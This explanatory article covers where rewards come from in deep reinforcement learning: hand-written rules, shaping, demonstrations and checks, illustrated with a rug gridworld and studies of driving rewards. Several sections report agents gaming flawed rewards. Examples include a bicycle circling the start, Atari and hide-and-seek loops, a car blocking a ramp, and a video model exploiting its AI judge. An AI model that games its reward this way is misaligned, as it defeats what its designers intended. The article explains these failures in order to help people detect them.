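# Where rewards come from in deep reinforcement learning: hand-written rules, demonstrations, preferences and verifiable checks

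## What is a reward, and where can it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the agent's actions, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train agents to master Go and the video game Dota 2, race simulated cars and control robots, and to train language models to act as assistants and solve mathematical problems.

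Supervised learning trains a network to reproduce examples, so the quality of the examples limits the result. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that learns from rewards can do better than any example it has seen, because it needs only a score for what it tries. But the agent then depends heavily on that score. The same algorithm will teach a robot to tidy a room or to wreck it, whichever scores higher. *MLREF* (2026), which presents a method for having language models write reward functions, describes the reward as the only part of the training objective that is specific to the task.

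### States, actions and returns

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.

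After each action the agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives at step $t$ enters the sum multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

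Both the policy and the environment can be random, so one policy may produce many different trajectories. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ makes $J$ the average return over them.

For example, a designer might want a robot to reach a door without stepping on a rug. This setting is adapted from a gridworld, a map of square cells, that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) used in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* to compare different kinds of human feedback. The designer values reaching the door at +10, each step at −1, and each step on the rug at a further −3. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the robot's three options have the following returns.

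| Option | Steps | Steps on the rug | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight across the rug | 4 | 2 | 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 |
| B: around the rug | 6 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| C: stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route B is best. The designer would as soon have the robot do nothing as have it walk over the rug.

Discounting can change this order. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the +10 at the end of route B shrinks to about 3.3 because it arrives on the sixth step, while the six step penalties add up to about 3.7. Route B now returns −0.4 and route A's return is also negative, so the best policy is to stay put. Choosing a discount factor is therefore also a decision about what the robot should do. From here on, the robot's rewards are undiscounted.

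Language models fit the same description. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. One full response is one trajectory. If a grader scores only the finished response, every reward before the last token is zero and the return equals that score.

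### Why the environment supplies everything except the reward

The room determines where the robot can stand, which moves it can make and what happens when it makes them. For a physical robot, these are set by physics, and for a simulated one, by the simulator. A language model's transitions are even simpler. None of these facts makes a step on the rug worth −3. Yu and colleagues write that states, actions and transitions belong to the environment, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

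Textbook diagrams and research software obscure people's role in designing rewards. The diagrams draw the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, and the software ships each practice environment with a reward function already included. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, traces the origin of the reward in Cart Pole, a classic exercise. The agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and it collects more reward the longer the pole stays up. Somebody decided that this was good behaviour and wrote the code for it.

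Even in Go, where the reward looks like a plain fact about the game, developers had to decide what counts as a win. The program AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. But in rare cases the winner depends on which rule set is used, and Mathewson notes that AlphaGo's developers had to adopt one set, the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any game.

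### The intended reward and the proxy reward

The numbers in the rug example are the intended reward, which expresses exactly what the designer wants. In real projects nobody has such a list. People know they want a helpful assistant or a careful driver but cannot write down the function that would score one. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, a computable signal that stands in for the intended one. Jeon and colleagues conclude that even a hand-written reward is only one piece of evidence about the intended reward, alongside evidence such as demonstrations and comparisons, and they offer one formalism that covers all of these.

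A proxy can work better than one that is closer to the intended reward, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They observed that reinforcement learning theory requires only that rewards be bounded in size, whatever their source. They distinguished a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history, from a reward function, which takes the agent's current state and returns the signal from which it learns. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, so it need not resemble fitness. Their setting was evolution, with natural selection in place of a designer, but the distinction applies directly to engineering. *MLREF* uses it to state the "reward design problem": given an environment, a training algorithm, a set of candidate rewards and a fitness function, find the reward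 whose trained policy scores highest on fitness.

In one of their experiments, the Hungry-Thirsty domain, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let agents learn under each one for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

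Many of these reward functions produced fitter agents than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of this penalty mattered a lot, because some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents kept drinking and ate too little.

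The hint about water helps because the agent has only one finite lifetime, and it learns sooner if the reward also reflects a condition that eating depends on. With unlimited time it would have little need of the hint, because Q-learning, the algorithm in the experiment, eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets. The worlds were tiny, and the researchers found the best rewards by trying every candidate on a coarse grid of values, which nobody can do when each candidate requires a full training run of a large network. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that designers should always copy the measure of success into the reward. It also qualifies the claim in *MLREF* that the choice of reward "entirely determines" the behaviour learned, since that behaviour also depends on the learner and the time it has.

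### Four sources

One way to sort proxy rewards is by who supplies the information in them.

A designer can write the reward by hand as a formula over states and actions. For example, Yu and colleagues describe a reward for a simulated walking figure that adds points for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts points for effort. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead takes an expert's trajectories and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would score well. A reward can also come from a judge who picks the better of two trajectories. A neural network trained on many such choices, called a preference model, learns to output a score. When the judges are people, training a policy on this model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Finally, a program can check the outcome against a fixed standard, such as a known answer, a suite of software tests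 or a proof checker. Training on such a verifiable reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

An AI model can take the human's place in all four roles, as the last column of the table shows.

| Source | In the rug example | An AI model in the human's role |
|---|---|---|
| A designer writes a rule | The designer types in +10, −1 and −3 | A language model writes the reward code |
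| An expert acts | A person steers the robot along route B | A stronger trained policy supplies the trajectories |
| A judge compares | A person watches A and B and picks B | A language model picks the better of two outputs |
| A program checks | A script tests whether the robot is at the door and the rug is untouched | A language model writes the tests, or decides itself whether the outcome passes |

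When a model replaces the person, it supplies the same kind of information, such as a comparison, but the costs and typical errors change. People still play a part. Mathewson argues that rewards ultimately come from humans in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of. The language models that now write or judge rewards also learned from human text.

The form of the information matters because it determines what can go wrong. A designer who notices that a written rule is missing a term can add it, but a reward that a network has learned from data has no line to edit. *RDA* (2026), which proposes an AI agent for reward design, gives this difficulty as one reason to return to written rewards. The algorithm that trains on the reward, however, can be much the same for every source. Pan and colleagues wrote RLHF, its AI-judged counterpart and RLVR in the notation of a single decision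 process, and found that the methods differ mainly in what the reward means and only secondarily in how the training works.

Hand-written rules and program checks overlap, since a person also writes the checker. The win-or-lose reward in Go, for example, could count as either. A useful way to distinguish them is by what the designer has to know. To write a rule for walking, the designer has to specify which features of movement are good and how they trade off against each other, whereas a check only requires a way to recognise success, and the learner works out how to achieve it.

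### Where curiosity fits

Some rewards, called intrinsic, contain no information about the task. They encourage behaviour that tends to help with learning in general, especially exploration. Rewards that concern the task itself are called extrinsic. A common intrinsic design trains a second network to predict the next state and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong, so that the agent seeks out situations that cannot yet be predicted well. Another counts visits to each state and gives more reward for rarely visited ones. A third, empowerment, rewards states from which the agent has a great deal of control over what happens next.

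By source, all of these belong with the written rules: a designer chose the formula, even though the numbers that go into it come from the agent's own experience. They rarely work alone. Yu and colleagues give the usual combination as a weighted sum,

$$r = \lambda r_{\text{int}} + (1 - \lambda) r_{\text{ext}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The weight needs care. A robot with a reward for visiting new cells will collect it on the rug as readily as anywhere else.

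Singh and colleagues doubted that anyone could precisely separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, since all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. Their other experiment shows why intrinsic rewards can be useful. An agent lived with two boxes, and to eat it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 of the 20,000 steps in a lifetime. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes from the start. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes before there was any food, and began to eat as soon as it appeared. Their practice looks like play, although the search selected reward functions only for fitness.

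Researchers have also applied this idea to language models. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reviews earlier methods that compute a reward from the model's own confidence in its answer, or from the entropy of its output (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). These methods don't need labels or a checker, but they give a high reward to a wrong answer if the model is confident in it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that authors do not use the terms "intrinsic reward" and "shaping" consistently.

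### Other ways to sort rewards

Yu and colleagues classify rewards by source (human or AI), mechanism (extrinsic or intrinsic) and type of feedback (demonstration, goal or preference). Their summary table has rows for seven of the possible combinations, including human demonstrations but not AI demonstrations. They discuss rewards that a designer writes by hand for a task in the text, but the table has no row for them.

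This scheme has no separate class for verifiable rewards, probably because it sorts ways of learning a reward from feedback, and a checker involves no learning. Comparing a model's answer with the correct one, or passing a proof to a formal solver, comes up only in a later passage on applications to language models. The closest category is the goal category, in which the reward is 1 if the state achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. That category also includes rewards that measure the remaining distance to the goal, which behave very differently in training. If rewards are sorted by who supplies the information, the all-or-nothing version is a program's check, while a distance formula is a written rule.

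Surveys of language models usually group checkers with other sources of reward. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, divides rewards into human feedback and automated feedback. The automated category includes a model criticising its own output, other models acting as judges, fixed rules, knowledge bases, and tools such as compilers. This division is useful for estimating the cost of human labour, but less useful for deciding how far to trust a reward, because a compiler and a model judge make different kinds of mistake. Pan and colleagues separate model-based rewards, rule-based rewards and self-reward, while Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of progress in LLM alignment*, separate rule-based, data-driven and hybrid construction. Both schemes separate checks from learned scores, but their "rule-based" categories include both tests against a known answer and any formula a designer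 made up. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, deliberately omit checkers because they concentrate on learned models. They sort these models by whether humans or AI supplied the preferences and by whether the model scores a whole answer or each step of it.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a table that groups methods for reasoning in language models by whether their supervision comes from verifiers, preferences or demonstrations. This is the closest grouping to the four sources used here. The fourth source, common in robotics and games, is a rule that a designer writes out term by term.

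### Fidelity, ease of optimisation and reward hacking

Two properties of a proxy reward matter most when choosing one. The first is fidelity, which is how well the behaviour that maximises the proxy matches what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer of the robot forgets the rug and keeps the other two terms. Route A now scores 6, route B 4 and staying put 0, so the best policy under the proxy walks straight across the rug. Fidelity is poor even though two of the three terms are exactly right, because it depends on the behaviour the whole proxy favours. The learning algorithm has worked perfectly, but a robot that takes route A is a small example of reward hacking, which means earning high proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

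Fidelity is hard to measure because the intended reward is usually not written down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility function, which nobody knows for driving. The paper proposes a set of sanity checks and claims only that they give a partial evaluation.

Ease of optimisation is how quickly and reliably a policy improves when trained on a reward. A learner improves by comparing attempts that earned different rewards, so it learns almost nothing when almost every attempt gets the same score. Sparse rewards, which arrive rarely and often only at the end, have this problem. If the robot chose each step at random from four directions, it would follow route A exactly once in 256 attempts on average, and route B once in 4,096. If the only reward is one point for reaching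 the door without touching the rug, an untrained robot will score zero many times in a row, with no indication of which move to change. A dense reward, which arrives at most steps, might add a little for every step that brings the robot nearer to the door.

The two properties can conflict because people mostly want an outcome, and outcomes come late. Rewarding only the outcome is faithful to what people want, but it makes learning slow. Reward shaping, which means adding extra terms to guide the learner, speeds up learning, but each added term is a guess about what leads to the outcome, and training will push the policy toward that term even where the guess is wrong. OpenAI Five, the system that learned to play Dota 2, trained on a weighted sum of many signals from the game that experts had chosen. Mathewson recounts that when its developers tried a reward based only on winning and losing,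 training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. The thirst penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment was also a guess, and it helped only within a narrow range of sizes.

*Wan-R1* (2026) tested several points along this trade-off by training a video-generating model to draw a path through a maze. Rewarding only exact matches to the best path captured the goal precisely, but so few attempts matched that the model had almost nothing to learn from. When any video that reached the goal received the same reward, the model learned to take long detours. When another AI model judged whether the maze had been solved, the video model learned to exploit the judge. Training went best with a dense reward for partial progress along the correct path. This reward was faithful to the goal and easy to learn from, but it required knowing the correct path in advance, which is possible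 for a maze but for few of the tasks people want AI to do.

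## What can go right and wrong when a designer writes the reward by hand?

A designer who writes a reward by hand usually lists the things that matter, finds a number to measure each one, and adds the numbers together with weights. The simulated walking figure that Yu and colleagues describe is a standard case. In general form, with control cost measuring how hard the figure works its joints, its reward is

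$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{survival} + w_2 \cdot \text{forward speed} - w_3 \cdot \text{control cost}.$$

A reward like this takes almost no computation, gives the learner a signal at every step, and is written in terms that anyone can read and change. But its weights are hard to choose. Suppose a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the walker falls. Survival earns 1 point per step, sprinting earns 4 more, and movement carries no penalty. A walker that stands still collects 1,000 points, while one that sprints and falls after 150 steps collects 750. If the designer halves the survival bonus, standing still earns 500 and sprinting until the fall earns 675. A steady walk would beat both under either setting, but early in training the policy may only be able to stand or fall forward, so a small change in one weight can decide which of the two it practises.

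The rug example shows a similar problem with fidelity. Without a rug penalty, the robot crosses the rug. A penalty of 1.5 per rug step, half the intended value, lowers route A's score from 6 to 3, below route B's 4, so the robot goes around. But suppose another room has no way around, and three of the four steps to the door are on the rug. The intended penalty gives that crossing a score of −3, so the robot should stay put. The weaker penalty gives it 1.5, so the robot crosses. A wrong weight can therefore produce the right behaviour in every room the designer tested and still fail in a new one.

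### A shaping bonus and its repair

Suppose the robot's designer adds a shaping bonus of 3 for every step toward the door, but no matching penalty for steps away from it. Every step still carries a penalty of 1. The net reward is then +2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, so each back-and-forth cycle adds 1. The robot can get more reward by repeating this cycle than by finishing, and with no time limit its total reward can grow without limit.

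Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they first gave the agent a reward for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, gaining reward on the half of each lap that led toward the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

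Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such hints safely. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to the next state $s'$ the term

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that a policy is optimal with this term if and only if it is optimal without it. They also proved that any shaping term of another form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

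The guarantee holds because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. If $\gamma = 1$, a move that raises the potential by 3 earns 3, and the move back costs 3. Over a whole trajectory of $T$ steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discount factor in the formula makes the same cancellation work for discounted returns:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

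If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect the ranking of policies.

For the robot, the potential could be −3 times the number of steps to the door, ignoring the rug. The start is four steps away, so its potential is −12, and the door's is 0. A back-and-forth cycle now gains 3, loses 3 and receives −1 for each of its two steps, so its total is −2, the same as before shaping. The table compares the two bonuses, again without discounting.

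| Behaviour | Intended return | With +3 for each step nearer | With the potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight across the rug | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B: around the rug | 4 | 19 | 16 |
| B, with ten back-and-forth cycles on the way | −16 | 29 | −4 |
| C: stay put | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Every entry in the last column is the intended return plus 12. Staying put also earns this 12, because the undiscounted version of the theorem assumes that every run eventually reaches a final state with potential zero. The designer therefore has to treat staying put as ending the run at the start, which raises the potential from −12 to 0. If the designer forgot this, routes A and C would no longer tie, and a robot with route B blocked would walk over the rug.

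The choice of potential affects how much the hint helps. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return from each state. With that potential, a best action receives zero reward on average and any worse action receives less, so the learner can tell them apart immediately. Nobody knows this function before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one grid used to test the method, each step gives a reward of -1 and moves the agent in its chosen direction with probability 0.8, or otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so the estimate for each state is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

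The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the rug term is missing, shaping will help the robot learn more quickly to cross the rug. The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy, so a misleading potential can still slow down a learner that has limited time.

### Loopholes in games

Similar loops occur in games whose rewards come from the score. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeated the same trajectory to keep collecting a small reward. In a hide-and-seek simulation where the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiding agents learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

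DeepMind (2020) calls this behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked correctly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* objects to both "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" because the terms blame an agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. It also proposes a test for loopholes, in which the designer takes a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. The test detects the loophole behind the robot's shuffling, since the trajectory scores 29 with the ten cycles and 19 without them.

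### Published rewards for driving

The same paper is the most detailed audit of hand-written rewards in a serious application. The researchers devised eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at a top robotics or machine learning venue. They studied ten in depth, mostly by corresponding with the people who wrote the rewards. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

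One check compares a trajectory in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost everybody would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

A stricter check is to calculate how often a car can crash before its reward makes staying parked the better choice. Suppose that a completed trip scores 100, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as more than half of the trips succeed. The designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million to make parking better whenever more than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. The researchers converted each reward's break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers.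 Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a task presented as a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

Such light penalties have a practical argument in their favor. An untrained policy crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. The researchers suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the collision penalty to its true value during training. Both methods let the designer help the policy learn without changing the final reward.

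Few of the published rewards made this separation. At least 13 of the 19 included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These habits usually go with good driving, but rewarding them can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the papers studied in depth used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy.

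The audit covers work published up to 2021, so it doesn't show how common these faults are now. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and it considered some of the checks impractical to do by hand. For instance, it is hard to establish whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour when a car can meet so many situations. Comparing a crash with a parked car, however, takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and this check revealed seven faulty rewards.

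### Trial and error

All eight teams that told the auditors how they had designed their driving rewards described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that the practice extends well beyond driving. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

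They returned to the Hungry-Thirsty domain to see how this process affects rewards. Runs lasted 200 steps, and each reward again consisted of four numbers. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards under different discount factors and learning rates, then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents trained on them spent not hungry.

A reward's rank under one setting was a poor predictor of its rank under another. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents got about 94,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but fewer than 13,000 with 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. In a smaller test on 107 rewards, the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one agent learn may therefore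 tune it to that agent, and a later comparison of algorithms on the same reward will favour the one used for tuning.

The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward whose optimal policy was right for every placement of food and water. Most of the others wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones, the same kind of failure as the weak rug penalty in a new room. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards did much better than their final choice with standard versions of the algorithms.

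Recordings of the sessions suggest a reason. Most participants (83%) rated how good it was to be in each state and entered those ratings as the rewards. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but an agent adds rewards up over time, and the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 for each step there with no risk, whereas if it sets out for food, it may become thirsty on the way and get −1 for each step back that it is hungry and thirsty. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

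Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. The study covers one small gridworld and gave participants only an hour. Still, the reward had four numbers, far fewer than a driving reward needs, and participants could measure success exactly.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

A flawed reward may look harmless while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested this by writing nine deliberately flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each proxy with a reward they treated as the true one. They then trained agents on the proxy, measured them on the true reward, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000,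 depending on the task.

In one traffic task, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward reflects average commuting time, and the proxy replaces this with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck there. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before there were visible signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but it had a political cost.

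The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden, with a visible change in behaviour. The kind of flaw seems to matter. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but for three of the four that measured something different from the true reward. It also fell for the ninth, which monitored speed only near the merge. This is a hint at most, because there are so few cases and because one of the other three misweighted proxies, used in Riverraid, failed in a different way. Agents trained on it at first improved on the true reward, then got worse as training continued.

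Some flawed proxy rewards did no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

A designer who looked for bad proxies by checking whether they rose and fell with the true reward would have missed most of the failures, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that exploited the difference. The researchers also tried detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one task. Because they planted the flaws themselves, their five failures out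 of nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. The experiment does show that tests on a weaker agent can keep passing until a stronger one behaves quite differently.

### Tasks that no such reward can express

In the cases so far, a better choice of terms or weights would have solved the problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that sometimes no choice of terms or weights will work. Their result covers Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier events. Nearly all the rewards above are Markov.

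A simple example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The designer wants the four policies that obey it (always north, always south, always east and always west) to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. But if always-north and always-east are both optimal, then both moves are equally good in any cell that both policies can reach. A policy that goes north in some of these cells and east in others will score just as well, even though it breaks the instruction.

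The obvious remedy is to add more information to the state. If the state records the direction of the first move, the reward can penalise any later change of direction. A designer who would forgive the robot one step on the rug but not two needs a state that records whether it has already stepped there.

Abel and colleagues proved similar limits for tasks that rank policies and tasks that rank trajectories. They also gave an algorithm that, for a small environment, either finds a reward that expresses a given task or proves that none exists. They sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. These limits matter less to a designer who needs only one good policy and doesn't mind if others score equally well. To use the algorithm, a designer must state exactly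 which policies or trajectories are acceptable, which is rarely possible in a task as large as driving.

### When a language model writes the reward

A reward written by a language model is still a readable formula, so people can run the same checks on it. A language model can also propose and test far more versions than a person has patience for.

*MLREF* searches for the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness. This automates the loop of trial and error, but a higher final score is evidence of better fidelity only if the fitness function captures what the designer wants. It does in Hungry-Thirsty. Driving has no agreed fitness function, and a search that scores policies by how quickly they complete a route could select a reward that penalizes crashes too little.

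The results of Booth and colleagues also apply to automated search. They observe that these methods usually find a reward first, then hold it fixed while tuning the network and other settings. Because the best reward changes with the learner, they suggest searching for the reward and settings together. That would raise the measured score but would not show whether it was the right score. A language model might improve fidelity more directly by suggesting a term that the designer forgot, such as one for the rug. But if the fitness function also omits the rug, a reward that includes it will score no better than one that leaves it out, and may score worse, because the robot takes two extra steps to reach the door.

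## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations?

Demonstrations can contain information that a written rule leaves out. For example, a designer may forget to write down a penalty for crossing the rug but still walk around it every time. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from an expert's trajectories instead.

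### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations, behavioural cloning, involves no reward. It uses supervised learning to train a network to output the action that the expert took in each state. This takes few resources because the learner never has to act during training. But the training data cover only the states that the expert visited, so a small mistake puts the cloned policy in a less familiar state, where it is more likely to make another. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, cite a known result that the loss relative to the expert can grow with the square of the trajectory's length. This is because a task that is twice as long has twice as many chances for a first mistake and more steps afterwards that can go wrong.

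A cloned policy also cannot adapt when the task changes. If the designer demonstrates route B and then moves the rug, the clone follows the old path even if the rug now lies across it. A robot that has inferred a penalty of 3 for each step on the rug can find a new route. This works only if the reward refers to the rug itself, not to the cells where the rug used to be.

Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with direct imitation on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a hidden reward. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. The comparison somewhat favoured IRL, which was given the locations of the regions and an exact model of the grid to plan with.

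### From constraints to matching features

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Let $R$ list the reward of each state and $V^E$ the expected return from each state if the agent follows the expert. Let $P_E$ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions and $P_a$ the table when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. The expert is optimal if, in every state and for every $a$,

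$$P_E V^E \ge P_a V^E, \qquad \text{where } V^E = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R.$$

These constraints mean that the agent can never gain by taking a different action first and then following the expert again. They are linear in $R$, so standard software can search for a solution. However, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Under that reward, crossing the rug, going around it and staying put are equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic for choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

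Abbeel and Ng avoided the need to find the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $w$ lists the unknown weights and $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. Policies with the same totals therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. In the rug example, the totals for route B are one door reached, six steps and no rug steps. Any policy with these totals has a return of 4 under the intended reward, even if the robot never learns the penalty for a rug step.

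Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a policy that is optimal for those weights.
3. Compute the new policy's feature totals, and stop if the margin has become small enough.

When the loop ends, some mixture of the policies it has found performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. The number of demonstrations sufficient to guarantee this depends on the number of features, not the number of states. However, each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

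They also tried the algorithm on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they looked through the resulting policies and chose one for each style, and each one resembled its demonstration. The inferred reward weights mostly made sense too. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the nasty one.

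The designer still has to supply the features. If the robot's feature list includes the door and the number of steps but not the rug, a six-step route that crosses the rug matches the demonstration perfectly. Omitting a feature can therefore do the same damage as omitting a term from a hand-written reward.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

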